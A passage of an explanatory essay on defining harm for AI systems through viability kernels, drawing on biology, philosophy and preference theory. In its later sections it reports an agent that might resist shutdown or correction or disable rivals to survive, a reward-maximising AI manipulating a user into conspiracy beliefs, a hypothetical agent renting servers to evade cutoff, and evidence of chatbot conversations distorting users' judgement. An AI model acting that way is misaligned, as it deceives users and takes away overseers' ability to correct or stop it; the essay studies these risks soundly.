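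A theorem by Richens and colleagues makes this tie a concern for AI. They call an objective factual if it depends only on the situation, the act and the outcome, as "keep as many people as possible in their kernels" does. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what the user wants, for any factual objective there is some change in the environment after which an AI pursuing it would choose needlessly harmful acts, even if retrained.

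They instead subtract λh from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the AI avoids harm. Any positive λ favours Treatment 1. They applied this method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. A dose lower than the one with the greatest average benefit could reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of that benefit.

### The two thieves again

The formula from Beckers and colleagues also works with T* as the utility. Suppose the default is the forager's full lifespan of 100 steps. When the first thief takes 2 units, the second thief does not steal. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that the first thief had not stolen either, the forager would have lived to step 100, so the first theft does 98 steps of harm.

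Now suppose that each thief takes 1 unit. The first theft leaves the forager with energy 3, still in the kernel, and the second pushes it out of the kernel. The table compares three ways of assigning the harm. The middle column uses a kernel that assumes no further thefts.

| Theft | T* lost compared with this thief not stealing | Takes the forager out of the kernel? | Harm by the causal formula |
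|---|---|---|---|
| First thief takes 2 units, and the second would have | 0 | Yes | 98 |
| First thief takes 1 of 2 units | 98 | No | 98 |
| Second thief takes 1 of 2 units | 98 | Yes | 98 |

When each thief takes 1 unit, the kernel test attributes harm only to the second theft, although the two thefts were identical. The other two measures attribute harm to both, but each gives a total of 196 steps when the forager lost only 98. These numbers can therefore show how much difference each theft made, but adding them overstates the damage.

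The causal formula gives the most natural answers for the thieves, but Richens and colleagues argue that too many people are to blame under it. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy marksmen watch. One will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second marksman kills the soldier. The formula keeps fixed the fact that the first marksman did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so under the formula the officer is to blame for a death he could not have prevented.

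The kernel test fails to attribute the harm to the marksman. If we leave both marksmen out of the dynamics, the soldier leaves the kernel before the shot. This happens when the officer decides not to help, if his help counts as available, or otherwise when the soldier falls in. The soldier is therefore already terminal when he is shot, and the shot takes away only the minutes he had left.

Richens and colleagues handle the thieves by ignoring the first theft's effect on the second thief. But if Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve, they say the comparison should include what Eve would have done. Someone therefore has to decide which effects of an act count.

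Whether an act counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, a self-driving car cannot stop before hitting a stationary car, so it steers into a fence and injures its passenger, Bob. If its only other option was the worse collision, the manufacturer can argue that the injury was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. The formal definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, but it does not settle the dispute.

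### Withholding help

In the standard case of withheld help, from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that Batman harmed him. Hanna accepts this if Batman would otherwise have handed them over, though the harm is small. A thief who steals medicine that someone is bringing to a dying woman seriously harms her, even though he only prevents a benefit.

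Beckers and colleagues use the default to separate such cases. Robin is not entitled to expect golf clubs, but he might be if he had caddied for Batman for years and received a new set every season. Leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where tips are expected, but not in countries where they aren't. Richens and colleagues say that a doctor who does not treat a patient does harm if guidelines require treatment, but a passing bystander who does not treat the patient does no harm.

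The viability definition needs a similar rule for whether other people's help counts among an agent's options, because the mathematics does not determine this. Suppose a bystander has the only cure for a dying woman's disease and keeps it. If his help counts as one of her options, she is in the viability kernel until he walks away with the cure. If it doesn't, she was already outside the kernel, and he did not remove her from it.

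The kernel has to take some help from others into account. Otherwise a newborn would be outside any kernel for a period longer than a few days, and a mother who abandoned her baby would not be harming it. One possible rule is to include help that others have a duty to give or have promised. That would cover parents, ambulance crews and a companion who agreed to carry the hiker's water, but not the bystander. However, it brings duties into a definition that was supposed to rest on facts about survival.

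### Hostile agents

The calculations so far have either left out other agents or assumed that they behave predictably. The guaranteed kernel instead accounts for the worst they could do.

Suppose a rival follows the forager and may take one extra unit of energy at each step that ends away from the food. A forager that starts d cells from the food has to end d − 1 steps on other cells before it arrives. Each of those steps can now cost 2 units instead of 1, so the forager needs energy of at least 2d − 1 to be sure of surviving, whereas it previously needed only d. (On the food itself, any energy is enough.)

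The guaranteed kernel therefore contains all 8 states on cells 0 and 1, and the 2 states on cell 2 with energy 3 or 4. That makes 10 states, compared with 14 in the ordinary kernel. The calculation depends only on what the rival is able to do, so the total is still 10 if the rival never steals anything.

The forager's freedom also shrinks. Starting on the food with energy 4, it could previously walk two cells away and return, but with the rival around it can be certain of surviving only if it goes no further than one cell.

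### Are threats harmful?

If harm meant leaving the guaranteed kernel, the rival would harm a forager on cell 3 with energy 4 just by turning up. That has some appeal, because the forager can no longer be sure of getting home. But hardly anyone would have a guaranteed kernel to leave if we allowed for everything that other people are physically able to do. Any driver could swerve onto the pavement, for example, and a pedestrian often has no move that would save her.

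Probabilities give more sensible results. Suppose the rival steals with probability p at each opportunity. A forager that starts on cell 3 with energy 4 and walks straight home can survive one theft on the way but not two, so it dies with probability p². If p is 10%, the risk of death is 1%, and the forager's expected survival time falls by about one step. If the rival never steals, the expected survival time does not fall.

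Threats also change what their victims believe. Suppose a gunman beside the only well in a desert tells a thirsty traveller that he will shoot her if she drinks. If he means it and cannot miss, she will die whether she drinks or not. He has changed her surroundings and pushed her out of the kernel before firing. If his gun is empty, she could drink safely, so she is still in the kernel, but she may believe him and die of thirst. The bluff then works like the lie about the forager's food, and counts as harm only if the kernel depends on what she believes.

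### When one agent must eat another

Sometimes agents cannot all stay viable. Suppose a starving lynx has caught a hare and can reach no other food in time. The hare will die if the lynx eats it, and the lynx will starve if it lets the hare go, so no course of action keeps both of them in their kernels.

The viability definition counts killing the hare as harm, even though the lynx has no other way to survive. Freeing the hare is also harm, because it takes away the lynx's last option. An AI with a strict rule never to push any agent out of its viability kernel therefore could not free the hare, and the lynx would die if it followed the same rule.

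Adding up survival times would produce a decision, though perhaps not an acceptable one. A lynx may eat more than a hundred hares in a year. If each hare would otherwise have lived for another year, the hares together lose more than a hundred years of life for every year the lynx lives. An AI that minimised the total loss would let the lynx and every other predator like it starve, unless the extra hares would then run out of food.

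Beckers and colleagues discuss a human version of the problem. Five patients each need a different organ to survive, and a healthy man named Billy is walking past the hospital. Killing Billy for his organs would save all five. If the default is that everyone continues in their present state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

Under the viability definition, the answer depends on whether Billy's organs count as available to the patients. If they do, the patients are in their kernels, and a surgeon who spares Billy lets five people leave their kernels. If they don't, the patients are already terminal, and Billy is the only person anyone could force out of his kernel. Most people would say that his organs are not available because they belong to him, but that is a claim about rights, which has to come from outside viability theory.

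## Which systems have a viability kernel of their own

So far we have assumed that the forager, the hiker and the lynx each have a viability kernel. But the mathematics lets an observer choose a constraint set for anything. Someone could let K be the states in which a sandcastle is standing, and compute which of those states would let it stand until evening. If choosing a constraint set were enough to define harm, the incoming tide would harm the sandcastle. A definition of harm therefore needs to distinguish limits that belong to a system from limits that an observer has chosen for it.

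### Limits that follow from how a system works

McShaffrey and colleagues call viability extrinsic when a modeller specifies the conditions for death, and intrinsic when those conditions follow from the processes that keep the system in existence. Most cell models use extrinsic limits, as does our forager, which dies at zero energy because we set that limit. Real cells have intrinsic limits, but nobody can yet derive them, partly because nobody knows which of a cell's processes are indispensable. For example, some white blood cells stay active for a while even after expelling their DNA to trap microbes.

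In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul derived the limits of something much simpler, a glider in the Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, an off square turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on square stays on if two or three of them are. A glider is a group of five on squares that arises from these rules without being specified in them. It changes shape as it moves and, every four steps, regains its original shape one square further along a diagonal.

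The glider's surroundings determine whether it continues. In one of its shapes, a glider fills the bottom row of a three-by-three block, the right-hand square of the middle row and the middle square of the top row. If an extra square is turned on two squares above the top one, it turns off at the next step and the glider takes its next shape as usual. If the extra square is instead two squares to the right of the bottom row, two more squares turn on beside the glider at the next step, and the pattern is no longer a glider. This limit comes from the rules and the glider's shape, not from a condition someone added.

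A system's viability limits still depend partly on how an observer defines the system. *Intrinsic Viability in the Game of Life* first defines the system's organisation and then works out every form that organisation can take, so a looser definition of a glider would give wider limits. The glider also has no controls, so it can't act to avoid a stray live cell.

Ashby took an organism's limits as given, whereas theories of self-producing systems try to explain why the limits exist. In *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos (2012) argue that the two approaches rest on different and often incompatible assumptions, so anyone who combines them has to explain how they fit together.

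### From metabolism to self-maintenance

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that metabolism gives an organism something to lose. An organism must constantly replace its matter or die, whereas a stone persists by keeping the same matter. Jonas also attributed a kind of inner life to every organism, but the viability definition does not depend on that claim.

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made the idea more precise in the 1970s with the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces both the components that carry out those processes and the boundary that holds them together. For example, a cell's enzymes help make its membrane, which keeps the enzymes from drifting away.

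A system is either autopoietic or not, so a starving cell is as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it dies. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to detect that it is approaching its limits and change course before reaching them.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard draws a similar distinction between simple and recursive self-maintenance. A candle flame shows simple self-maintenance. As *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* explains, its heat vaporises wax and drives air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste. But the flame cannot do anything different when the wax runs low, whereas a bacterium that senses food getting scarcer tumbles and sets off in a new direction. This is recursive self-maintenance, in which a system switches between ways of keeping itself going as conditions change.

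In viability theory, a flame has a constraint set of its own, because combustion stops below a certain temperature regardless of what any observer thinks. A bacterium has controls as well as a constraint set, so its viability kernel can include precarious states.

The same idea gives an account of biological function. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) describes the organisational account, on which a part has a function if its activity helps maintain the organisation that makes that activity possible. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it keeps alive the body that keeps the heart alive. The heart's thumping sound does nothing for the body, so making it is not a function. A thermostat's function, by contrast, comes from the people who design and use it.

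Ruth Millikan instead defines a trait's proper function by its history, as whatever earlier copies of the trait did that explains why organisms still have it. The two accounts differ on the honeybee's sting. When a worker bee stings a mammal, the barbed sting stays in the skin, tears out part of her abdomen and kills her, so using it is harmful by the standard of her own survival. By Millikan's standard the sting has still worked properly, because stings of this kind protected earlier colonies.

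Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, also insist that nobody can fully explain why an organism is adapted without referring to natural selection. They are surely right, but history does not determine which states will kill the organism today. If an exact duplicate of a bacterium came together by chance, it would have no proper functions in Millikan's sense, but it would have the same kernel as the original. The viability definition therefore fits the organisational account better.

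### Eight candidates

These ideas suggest three tests for whether a system has a viability kernel of its own. The system should cease to exist outside its limits, not merely stop being useful. Its own activity should keep it within those limits, and it should be able to change what it does when it is in danger.

| | Ceases to exist outside its limits | Maintains itself | Changes course in danger |
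|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virus outside a cell | Yes | No | No |
| Tumour | Yes | Yes | Yes, through its cells |
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Company | Partly a matter of law | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that recharges itself | No | Only its battery charge | Yes |
| Language-model agent | No | No | Not to keep itself in existence |

A thermostat can switch on the heating, but it is regulating the room. It would be just as intact at 10°C as at 20°C.

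Soap can destroy a virus particle, but outside a cell the particle, like a sandcastle, has no metabolism and does nothing to preserve itself. Inside a cell, the virus's genes redirect the cell's machinery to make more viruses. Some biologists regard the infected cell as the living form of the virus, and that cell maintains itself for a time.

A tumour is made of living cells, each with its own viability kernel. When short of oxygen, many tumours prompt the body to grow new blood vessels towards them. A tumour usually dies with its host, but one that spreads between dogs when they mate has outlived the dog it began in by thousands of years. Removing a tumour therefore pushes the tumour, but not the patient, out of its viability kernel.

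A company uses its revenue to pay staff, whose work brings in more revenue, and it can drop a failing product. But a court can sometimes let a company keep trading when it can't pay its debts, so its limits depend partly on rules that people can change. Unlike a cell's enzymes, a company's staff existed before they joined and can survive its collapse.

*Every body's gotta eat* argues that a system has its own existence as a goal only if it actively seeks energy to rebuild the structures it consists of, which would otherwise fall apart for good. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low seeks energy, as a bacterium does, but the electricity turns its wheels and does not replace them when they wear out. If its battery goes flat in the hallway, someone can carry it back to the dock and nothing has been lost.

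### Does it matter that software can be paused?

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly runs a language model to choose actions, such as searching the web or editing files. If its operator stops it for a week and restarts it from the saved state, it can continue from where it stopped.

Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, argue that software has no stake in continuing, because it can change from one computational state to another without needing those changes to exist. They compare it with dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing small grains. Under the right conditions the grains form helices, which disperse as soon as the flow of charged particles stops, so nobody can pause them. Hinrichs and colleagues conclude that these plasmas meet the physical conditions for minimal autonomy. They do not claim that plasmas are alive, and they acknowledge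 that laboratory plasmas depend on an external voltage.

Even while they are running, today's language-model agents do not maintain their stored weights or the computers they run on; engineers and power companies do. This is a better reason to exclude them than the fact that they can be paused. Some bacteria form spores that survive harsh conditions with almost no metabolism, and few biologists would conclude that these bacteria have no limits of their own.

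A harder case would be an agent that earned money to rent its own servers and moved to another provider when one threatened to cut it off. It would maintain its access to computing much as a company maintains its workforce. It would depend on chips made by others, as animals depend on oxygen they don't make.

Researchers disagree about whether software could maintain itself in the relevant sense. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* cites earlier work as showing that autopoietic entities are possible in computational media. Hinrichs and colleagues hold that self-maintenance requires a continuous flow of energy through the physical system itself.

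*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) helps to locate the disagreement by dividing precariousness, roughly a system's tendency to fall apart without continuous upkeep, into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Each kind depends on which aspects of the system are hardwired from the start and which emerge and need maintenance. A glider in the Game of Life can break up, but the game's rules never wear out and need no fuel within the game. A bacterium, by contrast, has to replace even the enzymes that do its repairs.

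No one yet has a reliable way to settle such cases. Hinrichs and colleagues proposed several measures, including one that compares how well a system's own past and its surroundings predict its future. They tested them on two simulated patterns, convection driven from outside and a chemical pattern that maintains itself. The prediction measure barely separated the two, at 0.948 for convection and 0.988 for the chemical pattern. Two other measures separated them in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Hinrichs and colleagues concluded that the single quantity they had tracked reflected how active each pattern was, and they do not claim to have measured a difference in self-maintenance.

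They also say that their framework would fail if a digital system reached human-level cognition without using a prohibitive amount of energy. That would show that thinking doesn't require self-maintenance, but not that the system maintained itself, since a program could outperform every human expert and still depend on people for its upkeep.

### When repair becomes too expensive

If a system exists only because it repairs itself, it should disappear when its budget can no longer cover the repairs. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* tests this with its simulated system, which moves around a ring and receives periodic additions to its budget. The test combines eight probabilities of damage, from 0 to 0.7, with eight amounts of budget used per repair, from 0 to 7 units. Repair always works if the system has enough budget for it. A state counts as safe only if the system is undamaged and has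 at least 1 unit left in its budget.

Across the 64 combinations, the kernel ranged from empty to 56 states. The paper also measures empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence its own future states, in this case its position two steps later. Median empowerment ranged from zero to 2.32 bits, equivalent to choosing reliably among five positions. It fell to zero along the same boundary where the kernel became empty, partly because the paper sets empowerment to zero whenever the kernel is empty.

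Every nonzero noise level in the sweep has the same effect on this kernel. A state is in the kernel only if some course of action is certain to keep the system safe. Whether the chance of damage is 10% or 70%, an ordinary move might end in damage, so the system has to repair itself at every step to be certain of staying safe.

A criterion based on averages would give different results. Suppose a system gains 1 unit of resources per step and each repair uses 4. If damage occurs on 20% of steps, repairs use an average of 0.8 units per step, which is less than the system gains. At 30%, they use 1.2 units, and the system will eventually run out. A kernel that requires certainty is empty in both cases, because damage could occur at every step.

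In a separate comparison, the paper counted any state with at least 1 unit in the budget as safe, damaged or not. The kernel had 64 states when repair was available and none when it wasn't. Raising the noise left the kernel with repair at 64 states.

These results show how an agent can disappear relative to limits that someone has chosen, but not that the limits are the agent's own. The paper describes its strictest safety rule as a deliberate modelling choice, and it assumes which actions the system can take instead of deriving them from the system's parts.

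### Can a cell be wrong?

Heras-Escribano and colleagues deny that self-maintenance creates norms. They argue that a norm differs from a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. They imagine a heavy smoker who is disposed to light up whenever he sees a cigarette. After his doctor warns him about his lungs, he still has the urge but stops himself. The norm can conflict with this disposition because it comes from outside him. On their view, a bacterium has no norms because it has only dispositions and nobody can correct it.

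Heras-Escribano and colleagues conclude that norms require a community that can correct its members. They support this with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1000, writes 1004, and insists that he is following the same rule as before. Some interpretation of the rule fits whatever he does, so if his own interpretation were the only standard, he could never be wrong. On this view, a cell's behaviour may fail to keep it alive, but that does not make the behaviour incorrect.

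This objection may not matter much for a definition of harm, because an act can be bad for a plant even if the plant has made no mistake. Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that cells have conditions of success and failure, and we need only those conditions to say that a cell has left its kernel.

They also find the theory circular, because it defines individuals by their actions, actions by norms, and norms by what keeps the individual going. The work on gliders, which starts with a pattern and derives the pattern's limits without mentioning norms, suggests a way out, but someone has to define the pattern first.

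Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, grants that viability can supply norms but objects that they are purely negative: states that threaten survival count as bad, and all other states count the same. He doubts that a value as thin as persistence could explain enjoyment or creativity. Adaptivity does not fully solve the problem, since on his reading an adaptive system aims only to restore itself and improves only by luck.

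Barrett mentions one reply, that a single organism can contain several autonomous "selves", each with its own conditions for continuing. If a pianist's way of life counts as one of these selves, an injury to her hand could destroy it even though her body would survive. The definition would then cover more harms, but someone would have to decide which selves count. Another reply is that a rule against harm only has to identify what to avoid. Barrett's objection is therefore stronger against viability as a complete account of a good life than against viability as an account of harm.

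### Having a kernel and mattering morally

Washing your hands pushes many bacteria out of their viability kernels. An AI with a strict rule against pushing any system out of its kernel could not use soap or antibiotics. Most of these harms either do not matter morally or matter very little.

Some philosophers think every living thing matters. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor argued that each organism is a "teleological centre of life", meaning its activities are directed towards its own survival and well-being. It therefore has a good of its own, whether or not it is conscious, and people can promote or damage that good. Taylor excluded machines because their purposes come from the people who build them. But an organism's having a good of its own doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to protect it. Taylor argued for that further step by asking readers to see humans as members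 of the community of life, with no inherent superiority over the rest.

Gary Varner argued that an organism can have an interest in something it does not desire. Sailors needed vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it, so they had an interest in something they could not have wanted as such. They could be said to have wanted it indirectly, because they wanted to avoid scurvy, but this is less convincing for a cat, which needs the nutrient taurine but presumably has no wish concerning its long-term health. If a need can ground an interest without a desire, plants can have interests too. Varner tied these biological interests to the functions that natural selection has given an organism's parts, and ranked them below interests that depend on desires.

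John Basl replies in *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019) that this argument also applies to artifacts, because designers select too, by keeping the versions of a product that work. If a history of selection gives a plant a good of its own, it gives a car engine one as well. Since hardly anyone believes that we owe engines moral consideration, Basl concludes that being alive isn't enough to deserve it.

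A defender of the viability definition can exclude engines by requiring that a system maintain itself, but tumours meet that requirement. It is no easier to believe that a surgeon should weigh a tumour's interests against the patient's.

According to the best-known alternative, only sentient beings, those capable of feelings such as pleasure or pain, can be harmed in a way that matters. Peter Singer argues that a stone that a schoolboy kicks along the road has no interests because it cannot suffer, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. Many who hold this view would say that a bacterium also has no interests, even though it can die.

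Sentience can determine who counts, and viability can measure some of what happens to them. But a system might be sentient without maintaining itself. If a language model could suffer, the viability definition would not count any of its suffering as harm. Hinrichs and colleagues would deny that a system could be sentient without maintaining itself, because they think the physical organisation behind self-maintenance is also necessary for consciousness.

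### Building machines that can die

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (October 2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues argue that artificial agents should be vulnerable, so that events in the world can damage their sensors, their motors or the processes that choose their actions. They argue that agents should also be mortal, so that they drift towards permanent failure unless they work to prevent it.

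Their definitions are close to those of viability theory. They call a state terminal if the agent can never act again once in it. This corresponds to death, whereas we have used "terminal" for states in which the agent is alive but doomed. An agent's integrity is compromised once it is bound to reach a terminal state in their sense, whatever its policy, which amounts to leaving the kernel. Its health is the probability that it keeps its integrity over some period.

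Christov-Moore and colleagues expect care for others to develop in several steps. To survive long in an unpredictable world, an agent should keep many options open, which means maximising its empowerment. Other agents can widen or narrow those options, so the agent often benefits from keeping them capable and cooperative. Over time, it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. It would also learn to avoid drastic actions, because it would have experienced damage it cannot undo.

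The evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment, an agent with no explicit goal of helping sacrificed some of its own freedom of action to let a simulated pet move around more, but only when the agent represented the pet's states. In another, two agents each had to keep their own internal variables in balance to survive. An agent did not help when it could only observe its partner's condition, but it did when the partner's distress also counted as a disturbance in its own drive. Vulnerability alone was evidently not enough to produce helping in that experiment, because the designers had to build in the connection between the two agents.

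An agent might also learn that other agents are useful only up to a point. If it could secure its future by disabling a rival, its drive to survive would not rule that out. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such strategies often backfire over long periods, but that is weak assurance when the agent is powerful.

They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. Their answer, which is still a conjecture, is that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction because they share some of our priorities.

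Success would also create new systems that could be harmed. Many of the proposed simulated agents would have an energy store or a damage counter, with limits that a programmer could change. A physical robot that rebuilt its own parts and could not be restarted after it failed would have a much better claim to a kernel of its own. Under the viability definition, permanently switching it off would harm it, so an AI with a strict rule against harm could not do so even if the robot were malfunctioning and about to injure someone.

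## Comparison with preference frustration

If harm is preference frustration, switching off a robot that rebuilds its own parts harms it only if it wanted to keep running. On this view, breaking a cyclist's arm harms him because he wanted neither the pain nor the weeks in plaster.

### The case for preferences

Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes the simplest version of the theory, on which getting what we want is good in itself for us and wanting something that doesn't happen is bad for us. Stronger desires count for more. A desire is fulfilled when the wanted thing happens, even if the person feels nothing. One argument for the theory is that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things she will never care about. The theory can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them.

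People sometimes want things because they are misinformed. Heathwood's example is someone who craves a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three kinds of preference. Actual preferences are the ones people happen to have, such as the craving for pie. Informed preferences are those they can form from accurate information and careful judgement. Ideal preferences are those they would have with complete information and unlimited mental abilities.

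Fumagalli defends the informed version, but ideal preferences can belong to someone too different from the actual person. The philosopher James Griffin remarked that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him caviar now would do him no favour. Heathwood thinks even a theory based on actual preferences can explain why eating the pie is bad overall for the person who eats it. Eating it satisfies one desire but frustrates many others, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike.

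Preferences also provide a way to compare different kinds of harm, which viability lacks. Survival time and time of crisis gave different rankings of six months of paralysis and the loss of two years of life for a patient. If full health has a utility of 1 and immediate death a utility of 0, the utility of each outcome is 1 minus the highest risk of immediate death she would accept to avoid it. If she would accept a 2% risk to avoid the paralysis and a 4% risk to avoid losing the two years, their utilities are 0.98 and 0.96. The harms are 0.02 and 0.04, so losing two years is twice as harmful to her. When an act has uncertain results, its harm is the loss of expected utility compared with a default.

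This calculation assumes that she can compare any two outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may not find either option better than the other, or find them equally good. If someone forces her to move, no single number represents how much harm that does.

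### Desires that adapt to deprivation

People who cannot get something sometimes stop wanting it. Khader's *Adaptive preferences* discusses people who content themselves with their own oppression and deprivation. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in southern India who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme drew their attention to it. If actual preferences define harm, keeping such women hungry harms them less once they have stopped hoping for food. Their bodies still need as much food as before, so any loss of survival still counts as harm under the viability definition.

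Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with adaptive preferences. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (Dorsey, 2018) argues that if these preferences are a problem, the reason cannot be that they are adaptive. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are rational, and distinguishes good ones from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them. If a pianist loses her hearing and comes to love painting, her preference is adaptive, but few people would say it counts for less.

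Khader warns that treating adapted preferences as failures of autonomy encourages others to discount what deprived people say. She suggests defining adapted preferences by their effect on well-being instead. That requires a standard of well-being that doesn't come from the preferences. Viability can supply part of that standard, because hunger threatens a woman's viability whether or not she complains. But it cannot explain what is wrong when a woman no longer wants the education she was denied, unless the lack of education threatens her survival.

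### Desires that an AI has changed

An AI can deliberately cause preferences to adapt. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) represent a person's preferences as part of the situation that the AI's actions can change. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later showing +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time breaks even at the second step and is ahead by the third, so it converts him whenever it has more than two steps.

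Judging the AI by Bob's final preferences is worse, because the AI should then convert him even if it has only one step. Judging it by his initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a believer, the AI will work to keep him one. Using initial preferences also gives a bad result for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. The AI encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, although his later self scores every step at −10.

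Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious standards accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. They also point out that the same numbers could describe an AI teaching Bob to enjoy opera, which many people would approve of, so the mathematics alone is not enough to distinguish manipulation from education.

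Bob stays in his viability kernel throughout, so an AI scored on viability gains nothing by converting him. But the definition doesn't count converting him as harm either, so a rule against viability harm would not stop an AI that had another reason to convert him, such as earning money from his clicks.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people approve of some conversations that may distort their judgement. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Most of those who acted on false beliefs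 that Claude had endorsed still believed them afterwards. Few of the reported consequences, which included lost money and damaged relationships, would count as losses of viability.

*Constructive Alignment* responds to Carroll and colleagues with limits on how an AI may change people. One restricts how far the AI may set a person's short-term wants against her longer-term values. Another restricts how dissatisfied she may be at the end, judged by the preferences she has then. Bob's case would meet this second limit because he ends up content, so the proposal also needs its separate limits on manipulation and false beliefs. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to populations, whose values also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

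*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends that an AI assistant follow agreed standards for a good assistant, and use the user's preferences as information about how to help her rather than aim to satisfy them. A good assistant doesn't pretend to know which of two hard choices is better. It lets the user's values change through reflection but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to harm other people. The assistant still needs to know what counts as harm to follow these standards.

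### Distant events and unknown preferences

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that seems fatal and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit knowing. On the simplest preference account, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible.

Heathwood considers counting only desires whose outcome affects the person's experience. The stranger's recovery then does not benefit Parfit, but this also implies that a spouse's undiscovered affair does no harm. Mark Overvold proposes counting only desires for things that could not happen unless the person existed at the time. That excludes the stranger's recovery and includes a friend's loyalty, but it also excludes a fan's desire for her team to win, which seems to matter to her welfare.

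Defining harm as loss of viability makes these restrictions unnecessary, because wanting something to happen does not by itself affect survival. The definition can still count distant causes as harmful. If someone secretly weakens a dam so that it is certain to burst tonight, and the people asleep in the valley have no way to learn of the danger, they may already be outside a viability kernel that takes their knowledge into account.

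Some beings cannot say what they prefer. Researchers can observe what an animal chooses, but a newborn has no informed preference about vaccination. Someone has to construct one for her, probably by asking what would keep her healthy, so here the preference account relies on the same facts as the viability account.

An AI can report preferences fluently but may not have any that matter to its well-being. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Heathwood's view that well-being depends on genuine attraction to something, not on a mere disposition to pursue it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines what models say with tests of what they do. Agreement between the two would be evidence of a stable disposition, but would not show that the model was genuinely attracted to anything. Defining harm as loss of viability avoids the question of genuine attraction, but it also leaves out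 any suffering a language model might have.

### Harms that leave the kernel intact

Suppose a dentist could pull a tooth with or without an anaesthetic, and the patient would survive with the same later health either way. The viability definition does not count the pain itself as harm. Anaesthetics carry a tiny risk of death, so a dentist who minimised expected loss of survival time would not use one if the patient could keep still.

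A defender could reply that pain evolved as a warning of danger, and that people who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. That explains why pain is useful, but it doesn't make pain hurt less when the body is not being damaged. A torturer can exploit this warning system, which his victim cannot switch off, without damaging her body.

A secret betrayal doesn't reduce a person's ability to survive, and neither does a landlord's hidden camera if nobody uses the recordings against the tenant. Humiliation may reduce it somewhat, because repeated stress can contribute to allostatic load. But if that reduction were the whole harm, humiliating someone with an unusually resilient body would be harmless.

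Someone blinded in an assault may live as long as before, particularly in a rich country, although she may have fewer ways to escape danger. Defining K by function instead of survival would count the loss of sight as harm, but many disabled people object when others assume that their lives are worse.

Barrett complains that viability ranks no state above another as long as the agent survives, and this complaint applies to all these cases. Viability gives an AI no reason to prefer a happy life to a miserable one of equal length and safety.

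### People who choose danger

Defining harm as loss of viability also counts some things as harm that many people would not. An AI could apply the definition as a rule never to push anyone out of her viability kernel, or as a goal of keeping everyone in. The goal is much more paternalistic, as hunger strikes show. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved themselves to death in 1981 survived between 46 and 73 days. For most of that time they could have eaten and recovered, so they were still in their kernels. An AI with the goal would force-feed them before they left them, while an AI with only the rule would leave the prisoners alone because they were starving themselves. The World Medical Association advises doctors that force-feeding is never ethically acceptable.

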